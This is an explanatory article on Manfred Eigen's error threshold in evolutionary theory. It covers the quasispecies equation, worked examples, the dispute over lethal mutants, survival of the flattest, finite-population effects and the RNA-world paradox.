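# Eigen's error threshold and the loss of information through imperfect copying

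## Eigen's model of copying, error and selection

In evolutionary theory, the error threshold is the rate of copying mistakes above which natural selection can no longer keep a favoured genetic sequence in a population, although that sequence still reproduces faster than every rival. The German biophysical chemist Manfred Eigen derived it in a 1971 paper on the origin of life, *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*. Researchers who study early evolution and viruses have used it since, and physicists became interested when they noticed that its mathematics resembles that of a magnet losing its magnetism as it heats up.

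The theory describes replicators, a word that Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, use for any object that reproduces itself and passes on its characteristics in a stable way. They present the mathematics as applying wherever heredity, variation and selection have a clear meaning, whatever the material. Eigen had in mind strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that is usually single-stranded. Each strand is a sequence written in a four-letter alphabet. Its genome length, L, is the number of sites at which the letter must be right for a copy to be exact. A mutation is a site where the copy has a different letter from the original. Mutations are heritable because the faulty strand serves as the template for its own copies. Fitness here means only the rate at which a sequence reproduces. A fitness landscape assigns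 a fitness to every possible sequence, and the sequence with the highest fitness is the master sequence.

### The question behind the model

Eigen opened with a chicken-and-egg question about whether the protein or the nucleic acid came first. In a living cell, the nucleic acids, DNA and RNA, hold the instructions for making proteins, and proteins copy the nucleic acids, so each depends on the other. Eigen thought the question had no sensible answer in that form because a closed loop has no starting point. He asked instead how a disorganised mixture of molecules could begin to select, keep and improve information, and he wanted the answer to follow from known chemistry and physics, without any new law of nature.

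Chance assembly cannot explain how a particular protein sequence arose, because a protein of 100 amino acids, each of one of twenty kinds, has about 10^130 possible sequences. By Eigen's count, oceans filled with a thousandth-molar protein solution would hold only about 10^42 molecules. He used a dice game to show the difference selection makes. A player with a twenty-sided die tries to produce a prescribed sequence of 100 results. Without any further rule, the game is practically endless. If the player may keep every position that has come up right, about 1,900 throws are enough, since five positions are right by luck at the start and each of the other 95 takes twenty throws on average. Real selection keeps partial successes much less reliably, and no molecule has a prescribed target, but the game shows why partial successes have to last. If correct positions kept changing back at random,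 the player might never finish.

Eigen also needed a definition of information. He pointed out that the communication theory of Claude Shannon and others always requires somebody to decide beforehand what counts as message and what as nonsense, and at the origin of life there was nobody to decide. In his theory, a sequence instead has value to the extent that it multiplies faster than its competitors under the conditions at hand.

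Eigen named three physical preconditions for this kind of selection. The system must be open, with energy-rich building blocks flowing in and spent ones flowing out, because selection cannot occur near chemical equilibrium. Each sequence must form faster than it decomposes, and at a rate that grows with the number of copies already present; otherwise the mixture would retain every useless mutant it had ever produced. Finally, no particular sequence must arise spontaneously at an appreciable rate, which the size of the numbers above guarantees.

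### A chain of copies without selection

Suppose first that nothing selects. Someone copies a text, throws away the original, copies the copy, and goes on like this. Let u be the per-site error rate, the chance that a given site comes out wrong in one act of copying. If the sites fail independently of one another, the chance that all L of them come out right is

Q = (1 − u)^L.

This is the copying fidelity, Q. For small u it is close to e^(−uL), where uL is the average number of mistakes per copy. The chance of making t successive copies without a mistake is Q^t.

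Q^t goes to zero as t grows, even if Q is only slightly below 1. With 100 sites and an error rate of one in ten thousand, 99% of copies are exact, but the chance that every copy in the chain has been exact falls to one half after 69 copies. With an error rate of one in a million, that takes about 6,900 copies. Lowering the error rate delays the loss proportionally but doesn't prevent it. A later error can undo an earlier one, but only if it occurs at the same site and restores the original letter. Over a long chain, these reversals only keep the text's match to the original at the level expected by chance.

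If a text and all its faulty descendants multiply equally fast, the proportion of exact copies falls to Q times its previous value in every round, however large the population grows. Eigen, starting from chemistry, reached the same conclusion that no stable selection of information can occur when all sequences are equally fit and copying is even slightly imperfect.

### Adding selection

Now let the master sequence reproduce faster than the rest. Its selective advantage, σ, is its reproduction rate divided by the average rate of its mutants. If we choose the unit of time so that the mutants reproduce at rate 1 on average, the master reproduces at rate σ. Let x be the master's share of the population.

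Masters produce copies at the rate σx. A fraction Q of these are exact, so new masters appear at the rate σQx, and the rest join the mutants at the rate σ(1 − Q)x. The mutants, whose share is 1 − x, produce copies at the rate 1 − x. The simple model leaves out the occasional mutation back to a master. Total output is therefore σx + (1 − x), or 1 + (σ − 1)x.

To hold the population at a constant size, something has to remove molecules at that same total rate, without regard to their sequence. Eigen imagined a reaction box with an adjustable outflow. Each type then loses members in proportion to its share, and masters disappear at the rate x(1 + (σ − 1)x). Subtracting loss from gain gives

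dx/dt = x(σQ − 1 − (σ − 1)x).

The outflow is what makes this a competition. As the master spreads, average reproduction rises and the outflow rises with it, so a sequence that could hold its own in a poor population washes out of a good one. Change stops when the expression in brackets reaches zero, at

x* = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1).

This share is positive only if σQ > 1, or Q > 1/σ. When σQ < 1, the bracket is negative for every positive x, so the master declines towards zero even if it starts as the whole population. The error threshold is the point where σQ = 1.

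The condition means that a master survives if its exact copies alone appear faster than an average mutant reproduces. Its faulty copies add to the competition. Eigen stated the result in a slightly more general form that allows masters and mutants to decay at different rates. If A and D are the master's rates of formation and decay, and A′ and D′ are the mutants' averages, the minimum fidelity is (A′ + D − D′)/A, which reduces to 1/σ when D = D′.

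Putting (1 − u)^L in place of Q and taking logarithms turns the condition into a limit on length:

L < ln σ / u, approximately.

Krug gives the limit in this form in *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution*. In *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence*, Turyshev (2026) rearranges it into a single "Eigen number", uL/ln σ, which has to stay below 1. The average number of mistakes per copy, uL, therefore has to stay below ln σ, which is 2.3 for a master that reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants.

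### A worked example

With that tenfold advantage (σ = 10) and a copying process that gets one site in a hundred wrong (u = 0.01), the approximate formula gives a limit of 230 sites and the exact one gives 229.

| Genome length L | Exact copies Q | σQ | Master's share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 6.05 | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.66 | 30% |
| 150 | 22% | 2.21 | 13% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.34 | 4% |
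| 229 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.01% |
| 250 | 8% | 0.81 | 0 |

With 100 sites, nearly two thirds of the master's offspring are defective, but the master still makes up 30% of the population. With 250 sites, the master disappears even though it reproduces ten times as fast as any other sequence. In the average time a mutant takes to produce one offspring, a master produces only 0.81 exact copies of itself. Once masters are rare, their share of the population therefore halves every 3.7 of these time units.

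Accuracy and advantage affect the limit very unequally. Halving u to 0.005 doubles the permitted length, to about 459 sites. Doubling it by selection alone requires raising σ from 10 to 100, and doubling it again requires raising σ to 10,000. A master with an advantage of only 10% could keep no more than 9 sites at u = 0.01.

Eigen concluded that the basic accuracy of copying has to improve as the amount of information in a species grows. He also saw that fewer mistakes leave fewer mutants for selection to act on. Evolution is therefore fastest when accuracy is just above the minimum, but at that point a small loss of accuracy would wipe out everything gained so far. In an interview published by Web of Stories, he later recalled another implication, that life must at first have had trouble gathering enough information for a whole apparatus of reproduction.

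### What the population loses above the threshold

Even well below the threshold, many strands carry mistakes. *The distribution of the quasispecies for a Moran model on the sharp peak landscape* (2013) gives a formula, valid for long genomes, for the share of the population with exactly k mistakes. With σ = 10 and an average of one mistake per copy, as in the 100-site case in the table, about 30% of strands are masters, 33% have one mistake, 20% have two and 10% have three. Strands with one mistake outnumber the masters, but they are divided among 300 different sequences (three wrong letters at each of 100 sites), so the master is still by far the most common sequence. Eigen called such a group of related sequences a quasispecies. He said in the same interview that what biologists call the wild type is really a whole spectrum of mutants.

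The cloud widens as the threshold approaches. By the same formula, the average strand carries about 1.4 mistakes at 100 sites and 7.7 at 200. Beyond the threshold, the population spreads almost evenly over all possible sequences. *Fitness landscapes and evolution* describes it as no longer "hooked" at the master, and *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution* contrasts an adaptive regime with a wandering one. With 250 sites and four letters, an average strand in the evenly spread population differs from the old master at about 188 sites, as a random strand would. The master's expected share is one in 4^250, or roughly one in 10^150, so no real vessel would be expected to contain a copy.

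This loss is usually called the error catastrophe, although in the model the population stays the same size, its members keep reproducing, and only information is lost. Below the threshold, an observer could work out the master from a sample of the population even if exact copies were scarce. At 200 sites only one strand in 25 is exact, but taking the most common letter at each site would recover the whole sequence, because the mistakes fall in different places on different strands. Above the threshold, the most common letter at each site in the sample is due to chance. The population would look the same whichever sequence had been the best one, which Bratus and colleagues describe as a population that "loses memory" of the master.

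### The full equation

The calculation with two groups puts every mutant into one class. The full model, known as the quasispecies equation, follows each possible sequence separately:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ wⱼ xⱼ − w̄ xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the share of sequence i, wⱼ is the reproduction rate of sequence j, and mᵢⱼ is the probability that an attempt to copy j yields i. The sum includes all production of i, whether by exact copying of i or by miscopying another sequence. The last term is the outflow, and w̄ is the average reproduction rate of the population. When errors occur independently at each site, mᵢⱼ depends only on d, the number of sites at which the two sequences differ. For a two-letter alphabet, Krug gives it as u^d (1 − u)^(L − d). Setting the master's rate to σ and all the others to 1, and dropping the terms for mutation back to the master, gives the simple equation above.

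There are as many equations as sequences, 2^L or 4^L, so nobody can solve the system by brute force for a genome of realistic length. Its general behaviour is still simple, because the outflow only rescales the shares, and without it the equations are linear. Some fixed mixture of sequences grows faster as a whole than any other, and the population eventually takes on the proportions of that mixture, whatever it started from. Selection in this model therefore acts on whole groups of related sequences. The mixture is the leading eigenvector of the matrix that combines copying and selection, and the average fitness at equilibrium is the leading eigenvalue.

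Bratus and colleagues know of no derivation of Eigen's continuous-time version of the equation from elementary events of birth and mutation. A version with separate generations has such a derivation and the same equilibrium, so the threshold is not in doubt.

At the threshold, one mixture of sequences overtakes another as the faster-growing. One is the cloud around the master sequence, which grows at a rate of about σQ, and the other is spread evenly over all sequences and grows at about 1. Back mutation, the accidental return of a mutant to the master sequence, links them. In a genome of five sites with two possible letters at each, one random strand in 32 is the master, so the mixtures overlap and one gradually replaces the other. With 100 such sites, the figure is about one in 10^30, so the link is practically absent and the change happens within a very narrow range of error rates.

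Bratus and colleagues show this by computing the equilibrium for a master sequence with fitness 10 and all other sequences with fitness 1, at lengths 5, 10, 50 and 100. The simple formula puts the thresholds at error rates of 0.37, 0.21, 0.045 and 0.023. As the error rate rises, the distribution changes gradually for the shortest genomes but abruptly for the longest, and after that abrupt change it hardly varies. The master's share falls to zero without a jump, while the rest of the population shifts abruptly from a modest number of mistakes per strand to mistakes at half of all sites with a two-letter alphabet, or three quarters with four letters.

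A perfectly sharp threshold exists only for infinitely long genomes. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* reports an exact solution for a close variant of the model and finds a true transition only in that limit. Cerf (2012), in *Critical population and error threshold on the sharp peak landscape for a Moran model*, lets L grow while holding uL fixed at a value a. In a very large population, the master's share then tends to (σe^(−a) − 1)/(σ − 1) if σe^(−a) is greater than 1, and to zero otherwise. The formula is the result of the simple calculation with e^(−a) in place of Q. For finite genomes, the location of the threshold depends partly on how it is defined. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2013), in *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution*, note that the literature contains nonequivalent definitions and propose their own, based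 on how close the population has come to the distribution that pure chance would produce.

### What the model assumes

The derivation rests on more than its few symbols suggest.

1. Offspring resemble their parents. Every sequence is the template for its own copies, and only a copying mistake can make a copy differ from it.
2. Copying errs, at a rate that stays above zero and does not improve or worsen as the population changes.
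3. Errors are random. Each site fails independently and with the same probability, and mistakes have no tendency towards better or worse sequences.
4. Something selects for the master, all the time and with constant strength.
5. One sequence is best and all the others are equally inferior. *Quasispecies on class-dependent fitness landscapes* (2015) calls this the sharp peak landscape; other landscapes can move the threshold or abolish it.
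6. Back mutation is negligible.
7. Nobody keeps a reference copy, a preserved original against which to check and restore later ones. Each generation has only the previous one to copy from.
8. The population is practically infinite and constant in size, building blocks never run short, and the outflow removes all sequences alike.

Neglecting back mutation is the least harmful of these simplifications. In the 100-site example, back mutation from strands with one mistake adds less than 0.05 per cent to the number of exact copies the master itself produces. Assuming that errors are independent affects the length limit much more than the threshold itself, because the condition σQ > 1 depends only on Q, the fraction of copies that are exact. If errors came in bursts, the same average number would leave more copies exact, and the permitted length would exceed ln σ/u.

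Without selection there is no threshold. At σ = 1 the permitted number of mistakes per copy is ln 1, which is zero, so the population loses its information at any error rate, as the chain of copies does. The constant population size in the last assumption means that the model cannot represent extinction, because the outflow always adjusts to match what the population produces, however little that is.

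Cerf objects in principle to assuming an infinite population. The threshold becomes sharp only when the number of possible sequences is astronomically large, and no biological population comes near to outnumbering them. His own model has a fixed number of individuals, m, and at each step a copy of one individual replaces another. In a finite population, chance can eliminate every master even below the threshold. Masters are therefore present most of the time only if, once established, they persist for longer than a population without them takes to produce the sequence again by chance. The persistence time grows exponentially with m, and the time to produce the sequence again is about 4^L steps.

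When mutation is extremely rare and σ = 10, this requires a population of about 0.6 individuals per site, or 60 for a genome of 100 sites. With u = 0.01, Cerf's formula gives roughly 800 individuals for 100 sites and 48,000 for 200. The required population grows without limit as the genome approaches the threshold length.

These numbers are stricter than most practical purposes require, because they are based on comparing how long the master persists with how long a search would take, which is some 10^60 steps even at 100 sites. By the same estimate, 400 individuals with 100 sites would keep their master for around 10^30 steps, long enough for any practical purpose, whereas 400 individuals with 200 sites would soon lose it. Population size thus matters most close to the threshold, where there are so few copies of the master that chance can eliminate them all. *Stochastic Multistability of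 Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* (2025) derives a generalised threshold that includes both the population size and the number of possible sequences, and finds that it can be far from Eigen's value when the population is not large compared with the number of sequences, or when that number is small.

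## When the threshold shifts or disappears

Eigen's threshold is sharp because he assumed a sharp-peak, or single-peak, landscape, where a strand loses its whole advantage with the first mistake and nothing more with further mistakes. In real sequences, a wrong letter may harm the strand slightly, do no harm, or kill it, and each of these possibilities can move or remove the threshold.

### When every mistake costs a little

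In this example, the genome has 100 sites with two possible letters at each. On the single-peak landscape, the master reproduces ten times as fast as any other sequence. On the multiplicative landscape, each mistake lowers the reproduction rate by 4.5%, so a random strand, which is wrong at about 50 sites, reproduces a tenth as fast as the master. The master's advantage over a random strand is therefore the same on both landscapes, but on the second it is spread evenly over the sites. The table shows the percentage of letters in an average strand that match the master once a very large population has settled down. A random strand would match at 50%.

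| Error rate per site u | Single peak | Each mistake costs 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.010 | 99% | 82% |
| 0.020 | 93% | 72% |
| 0.022 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.023 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.050 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.100 | 50% | 55% |

The single-peak landscape preserves the sequence better than the multiplicative landscape up to an error rate of 0.022, but the sequence is completely lost by 0.023. On the multiplicative landscape, losses begin at a lower error rate but never increase suddenly.

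The reason is how selection acts on a single site. With a single peak, the letter at one site affects fitness only in strands that are correct at the other 99. As exact copies become rarer, a further mistake makes a difference in fewer strands, and selection fails at all the sites together. On the multiplicative landscape, a wrong letter reduces fitness by 4.5% regardless of the rest of the strand. Each site therefore reaches its own balance between error and selection, as if it were a genome of one site, which is too short to have a sharp threshold.

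The share of exact copies is a poor measure of how much information such a population has kept. At u = 0.01, exact copies make up about 30% of the population on the single-peak landscape and about four in a billion on the multiplicative one. Yet the most common letter at every site in the multiplicative population is still the correct one.

If an error at each additional site also lowers the reproduction rate by 4.5%, the genome can grow without losing accuracy per site. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, consider this hardly realistic, since each correct letter added to the genome would have to multiply its reproduction rate again. If the total advantage stays at tenfold and is spread over more sites, the share of correct letters at u = 0.01 falls from 82% with 100 sites to 72% with 200 and 56% with 1,000. Imperfect copying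 still limits how much information selection can maintain, but accuracy declines gradually as the genome grows, without a sharp threshold.

Bratus and colleagues mention this kind of landscape, called "Fujiyama", as one of the few that allow an exact solution. It is multiplicative in Eigen's model. In the related Crow–Kimura model, where mutations happen during a strand's life and copying is exact, the corresponding landscape is additive, with each mistake subtracting a fixed amount. Bratus and colleagues also prove for the Crow–Kimura model that the population approaches the distribution of pure chance on every landscape if the mutation rate is high enough. They define the threshold by closeness to that distribution, so under their definition every landscape has one, though it may not be sharp.

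### The dispute over lethal mutants

Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, argued that an error threshold cannot occur if some mutants are lethal. On Eigen's landscape every mutant can reproduce, and above the threshold the mutants displace the master sequence because there are so many of them. Lethal mutants leave no copies, so they don't compete with it. Wilke reasoned that if sequences with enough errors cannot reproduce, a few copies of the master will always remain, provided that the population is infinite and of constant size. Since viruses have many lethal mutants, he concluded that they cannot have an error threshold in Eigen's sense.

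He relied on a proof that Wagner and Krall published in 1993. They studied a chain of genotypes with equal mutation rates, in which each genotype can mutate only to the next one down. They used "threshold" to mean the highest mutation rate at which the fittest genotype survives without help from back mutation.

A small example shows why lethality matters in such a chain. Suppose that the best genotype reproduces at rate 3 and that a fraction μ of its offspring move one step down. If the chain is endless and every genotype reproduces at a rate of at least 2, the lower genotypes as a group lose nothing to mutation, because their mutants stay in the group. The best genotype then disappears once 3(1 − μ) falls below 2, at μ = 1/3. If reproduction falls to zero further down the chain, the lower genotypes cannot maintain themselves, and the best genotype survives at any mutation rate below 1.

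Takeuchi and Hogeweg objected that real sequences do not form a chain. A sequence of 50 sites has 50 immediate neighbours, and one act of copying can change several letters. Their model has 50 sites with two possible letters at each, and every mistake lowers the reproduction rate by 1%. Without lethal mutants, the model showed the gradual fading described above. When they made 95% of mutants lethal and scattered these evenly over all possible sequences, the master's share dropped abruptly at a critical error rate. That rate was lower for longer genomes, as in Eigen's model.

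Their explanation is that one act of copying can correct an old mistake and make a new one. A strand with one mistake can therefore have offspring that also have one mistake, at a different site, in addition to its exact copies. The master has only its exact copies. If f₀ and f₁ are the reproduction rates of the master and of strands with one mistake, and κ is the fraction of mutants that are viable, the master can survive without back mutation only if

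f₀/f₁ > 1 + κ(L − 1)(u/(1 − u))².

With 50 sites and a disadvantage of 1%, this puts the threshold no higher than about u = 0.014 if all mutants are viable, and no higher than about 0.06 if 5% are. Lethality therefore raises the threshold but removes it only in extreme cases.

Under Wagner and Krall's definition, which this calculation uses, the multiplicative landscape has a threshold even without lethal mutants. Takeuchi and Hogeweg then applied a stricter definition, under which the population, with back mutation included, must spread away from the master suddenly as the error rate rises. The multiplicative landscape met this condition only when lethality was high. They confirmed the result by tracing ancestry. Almost the whole population descends from the master at low error rates, but above the threshold it descends from strands that were wrong at about half their sites. A simulated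 population of about 100,000 behaved in much the same way, but its threshold was somewhat lower, and near that threshold its ancestry switched back and forth at random between the two states.

Wilke accepted the counterexample in a response printed with their article. He wrote that Wagner and Krall's proof still held for a chain, but that he had been wrong to extend it to higher-dimensional landscapes. He maintained that the existence and position of a threshold depend on the landscape and that extinction is a separate matter. His opponents' results are consistent with both points.

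Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, give a formula that makes the effect of lethal mistakes easier to see. If a mistake at any of n particular sites kills the strand, master and mutants alike lose offspring through those sites, and the condition for the master's survival becomes

σ(1 − u)^(L − n) > 1.

Here σ is the master's advantage over viable mutants. With σ = 10 and u = 0.01, the limit is 229 sites, counting only those where a strand can survive a mistake. If every mistake is lethal, the master has no competitors and can disappear only if the whole population dies out.

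Some of the disagreement was over the meaning of "threshold". Tejero and colleagues repeat a distinction by Hermisson and co-workers between four kinds: an abrupt change in average fitness, the loss of the fittest sequence, the point beyond which more errors no longer change fitness, and an abrupt change in some other trait of the population. On the single-peak landscape all four occur at the same error rate, so Eigen needed only one term. On other landscapes they may occur at different rates, or some may not occur at all.

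### Back mutation and redundancy

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduce the problem to two types. In their main example, type A₁ has three offspring and type A₂ has two. Mutation turns a fraction 2μ of A₁'s offspring into A₂ and kills a fraction μ of A₂'s. Each type's success depends on its replacement rate, the number of offspring of the same type as the parent. This is 3(1 − 2μ) for A₁ and 2(1 − μ) for A₂. The two rates are equal at μ = 0.25. As μ rises from 0 to 0.25, A₁'s share of the population falls linearly from 100% to zero.

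If both types lost the same fraction of their offspring to mutation, A₁ would have the higher replacement rate at every value of μ, and there would be no threshold. An error threshold exists only if mutation harms the favoured type more than its rival.

If some of A₂'s offspring mutate back into A₁, then A₁ never vanishes and, strictly speaking, there is no threshold. At μ = 0.25, where A₁ would otherwise be gone, it still makes up about 5% of the population if one in a thousand of A₂'s offspring revert, and about 28% if one in twenty do. In a long genome, back mutations are too rare to matter.

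Redundancy has a larger effect. Many different genomes can have the same function, and biologists call a set of such genomes, linked to one another by single mutations, a neutral network. If a fraction α of all single-letter changes leave the favoured function intact, only the remaining changes count as errors. By Tejero and colleagues' version of the threshold formula, the permitted length is then approximately

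L < ln σ / (u(1 − α)).

In the example with σ = 10 and u = 0.01, the limit rises from 229 sites to 459 if half of all changes are harmless. Selection then preserves the function, but the population drifts among the equivalent genomes and loses any particular one of them whenever the error rate is above zero.

Redundancy in the rival has the opposite effect. Bull and colleagues replaced A₂ with a row of equally fit genotypes that can mutate into one another. More of the mutants then stay within the row, which raises its replacement rate, so A₁ is outcompeted at a lower error rate. The effect grows with the size of the row. Eigen's landscape is the extreme case, because all sequences except the master form one enormous network, and practically no mutation leads out of it.

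### Several thresholds in one genome

A genome with more than one function can lose them one at a time. For example, a genome might have two stretches of 100 sites each, where an intact first stretch multiplies the reproduction rate by ten and an intact second stretch doubles it. Because the effects multiply and the errors are independent, each stretch has its own threshold, 0.023 for the first and 0.007 for the second. At u = 0.01, about 30% of the population has the first function intact, while the second has vanished, even though it would still double a strand's reproduction rate.

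Bull and colleagues computed a more complicated case, a genome of 40 sites without back mutation whose fitness falls in steps as mistakes accumulate. At low error rates the population keeps the perfect sequence. Above a first threshold it loses this sequence and settles among genomes with 5 to 14 mistakes, and above a second threshold among those with 15 to 31. It never settles among genomes with 1 to 4 mistakes, although they are fitter than those with more, because this step is so narrow that mutation carries too many offspring off it.

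Wilke calls such a succession of thresholds an error cascade, a term he takes from Tannenbaum and Shakhnovich. Bull and colleagues expect it to appear in a real genome as the loss of letters where mistakes do little harm, while letters where mistakes are very harmful remain. The change might affect only a few sites, which would make it hard to recognise in a sample of sequences.

### Survival of the flattest

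Error tolerance can also determine which of two types wins when they are not closely related. Suppose a fast type reproduces at rate 10 but needs 100 sites copied correctly, while a slow type reproduces at rate 5 and needs only 20. At u = 0.005, the fast type produces intact offspring at a rate of 6.1 and the slow type at 4.5. At u = 0.01, the rates are 3.7 and 4.1, so the slow type wins. The outcome changes at about u = 0.0086, well below the error rate of 0.023 at which the fast type would lose to its own mutants if they reproduced at rate 1.

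This effect is known as "survival of the flattest", because the slow type occupies a low, broad hill in the fitness landscape, where most mutations make little difference. Caltech introduced the phrase to the public when it announced an experiment that Wilke and four colleagues published in 2001. They worked with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. From each of 40 ancestors they bred two populations under conditions that differed only in the mutation rate, which was four times as high in one as in the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-rate population. The experimenters then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program gained the advantage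 as the rate increased.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the contests between programs 54 to 272 instructions long. The original contests, in populations of 3,600, had used the same random starting priorities every time a given pair competed. The slower program began to win in them at between 0.88 and 3.66 mutations per genome, with a mean of 1.39. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities for each contest, the mean rose to 2.05. One pair showed no consistent pattern, and in another the critical rate fell from 3.5 to 0.5. The effect held up, but the critical rate depended partly on the random starting priorities.

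They doubted that it occurs in natural viruses, whose mutation rates are usually about one per genome or lower. They put the error threshold at about one mutation per genome, below most of the critical rates they had found. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the threshold in Eigen's formula is ln σ mutations per genome, which equals one only when σ is about 2.7.

The effect of population size on the threshold is also unsettled. Comas and colleagues found no general effect in populations of 250 to 10,000, but *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* reports a strong one.

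In simulations from *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the proportion of lethal mutations fell during evolution at a high mutation rate while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common, as one would expect if selection favoured tolerance of errors. But a flat landscape does not guarantee success, even at high mutation rates. In simulations from *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, steep populations competed against flat ones with comparable overall replication rates. The steep populations won all but one contest, and the one that lost was already very close to its own error threshold.

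Tejero and colleagues regard error catastrophe as a special case of survival of the flattest. In the single-peak model, nearly every offspring of a mutant is another mutant, so the mutants as a group lose almost nothing to copying errors. At the threshold, this tolerance exactly makes up for their slower reproduction. Beyond it, the mutants are the fitter group, and selection still operates but favours them. To distinguish the terms, Tejero and colleagues propose calling the process error catastrophe when a master loses to its own mutants, and survival of the flattest when one quasispecies displaces another without any mutation between the two.

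They show how the two processes can interact in a contest between quasispecies A and B. A's master reproduces at rate 10 and its mutants at 6, while B's master reproduces at 8 and its mutants at 5. A's master is about twice as sensitive to errors as B's. A wins at error rates below 0.028, and B's more tolerant master takes over above that. At 0.034, A's master would lose to A's mutants even if B were absent. Further errors barely affect those mutants, and above 0.041 they displace B, so A wins again but without its master sequence.

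Tejero and colleagues conclude that it is inaccurate to speak of an information crisis at the threshold, because any selection process replaces some information with other information. That is reasonable if the question is whether a population is adapting. But the master's information is still lost, which matters if the goal is to preserve that particular information.

### Chance in small populations

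All of these results change when the population is small enough for chance to matter. In the 100-site example at u = 0.01, a population of one million would contain about 300,000 exact copies on the single-peak landscape. On the multiplicative landscape, the expected number is 0.004, so it would normally contain none, even though selection favours every correct letter.

The best strands in the population may also be few, and by chance they may all fail to leave an exact copy. If back mutation is negligible, the population cannot recover their sequence. The strands with one more mistake are now the best, and they can be lost in the same way. Geneticists call this Muller's ratchet, because it turns in only one direction. Wilke stresses that an error threshold, unlike the ratchet, exists even in an infinite population. Bull and colleagues add that a finite population loses its master much faster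 above the threshold, where selection favours the replacement, than below it, where the loss is due to chance alone.

As a rule of thumb, they expect a finite population to behave much like an infinite one if the population size times the mutation rate is well above one. If the product is far below one, each mutation spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. The population then has a single prevailing type instead of a cloud of mutants. The prevailing type changes from time to time, and fitter types tend to prevail for longer. This tendency is weaker in smaller populations.

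Under soft selection, the population is assumed to always refill to a constant size, so the ratchet alone does not shrink it. Under hard selection, a population shrinks if its members reproduce too slowly. A smaller population loses its best members to chance more easily, which slows reproduction further and makes the population smaller still. This feedback, called mutational meltdown, ends in extinction. According to Wilke, it can happen on any landscape if the population is small enough, the mutation rate high enough or hard selection strong enough.

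Copying that is too accurate can also keep the master from dominating. *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* describes this as a "fidelity catastrophe". Suppose that an inferior variant happens to become common in a small population. Because copying is accurate, nearly all its offspring are of the same kind, so it may take over completely before other variants reappear by mutation. It then remains in place until another chance fluctuation lets a different variant take over. If mutants reproduce at rate 1 and every variant dies at rate D, this behaviour becomes possible when the population is smaller than

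N = (m − 1)((σ + 1)Q − 1 + D) / (2(1 − Q)),

where m is the number of possible variants. As copying becomes perfect, 1 − Q approaches zero and the population needed to avoid the effect grows without limit.

A simulation with 16 variants (sequences of four sites, each with two possible letters) showed both kinds of behaviour. With about 1,600 individuals and an error rate of 0.003 per site, the shares of the variants fluctuated around the values that Eigen's equations predict. With 100 individuals and an error rate of 0.00016, one variant at a time filled the whole population for long periods, regardless of how much it differed from the master. The formula gives critical population sizes of about 1,200 and 24,000 for these two error rates. It reproduced the general trend across the simulations but overestimated the size at which the behaviour changes. The master's advantage was also very small,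 about 3% in the first case and 0.16% in the second, so chance could easily override selection.

The more surprising claim is that for long genomes, where the number of possible sequences far exceeds the population size, the error threshold and the fidelity threshold approach the same value, leaving almost no range of error rates that avoids both. This would apply to every real population, even with genomes of only 100 sites.

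How much this matters in practice depends on how often the switches happen, which the calculation does not cover. The same article includes the caveat that a master with a large advantage might hold its place for an extremely long time. Cerf's estimate of how long a few hundred individuals can keep their master supports this. Redundancy may weaken the result further. If many sequences have the same function, the relevant number of variants could be far smaller than 4^L, and the range of safe error rates might be wide again.

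## The first self-copying molecules

Eigen wanted to explain how life began, but his threshold made that harder. Accurate copying needs an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up and guides a chemical reaction. An enzyme that accurate is long, so the genome that encodes it must be long too, and a long genome survives only if copying is already accurate. This problem is known as Eigen's paradox. In *Real ribozymes suggest a relaxed error threshold*, Kun, Santos and Szathmáry (2005) summarize it as "no enzymes without a large genome and no large genome without enzymes".

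In 1971 biologists knew only enzymes made of protein. A gene of 100 letters encodes a protein of 33 amino acids, which is very short for an enzyme. In the following decade they discovered ribozymes, enzymes made of RNA, and many now believe life went through an "RNA world" in which RNA strands were both genes and enzymes. A strand that copies RNA would be its own gene, with no need for proteins. That shortens the genome but doesn't remove the paradox, because until recently every good RNA-copying ribozyme had about 150 to 300 letters.

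### Copying without enzymes

RNA can be copied slowly without an enzyme. Chemically activated letters pair with the letters of a strand and link up into a complementary strand, which serves as the template for a copy of the original. Estimates of the error rate run from one letter in ten to one in a hundred. With a tenfold selective advantage, these rates limit a strand to between about 22 and 229 letters. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, consider even 1% optimistic and put the limit at that rate at 100 letters, which assumes an advantage of about 2.7. *RNA World Modeling* attributes the same limit to the biologist John Maynard Smith.

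Some chemists are more hopeful. Prywes, Blain and colleagues (2016), in *Nonenzymatic copying of RNA templates containing all four letters*, sped up the reaction with short activated pieces of RNA and judged the resulting accuracy sufficient for a genome that encodes working ribozymes. A wrong letter also slows the addition of the next one, so finished copies contain fewer mistakes than expected from the raw error rate. But Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, points out that this stalling leaves many strands unfinished, and that nobody has yet demonstrated enzyme-free replication over several generations.

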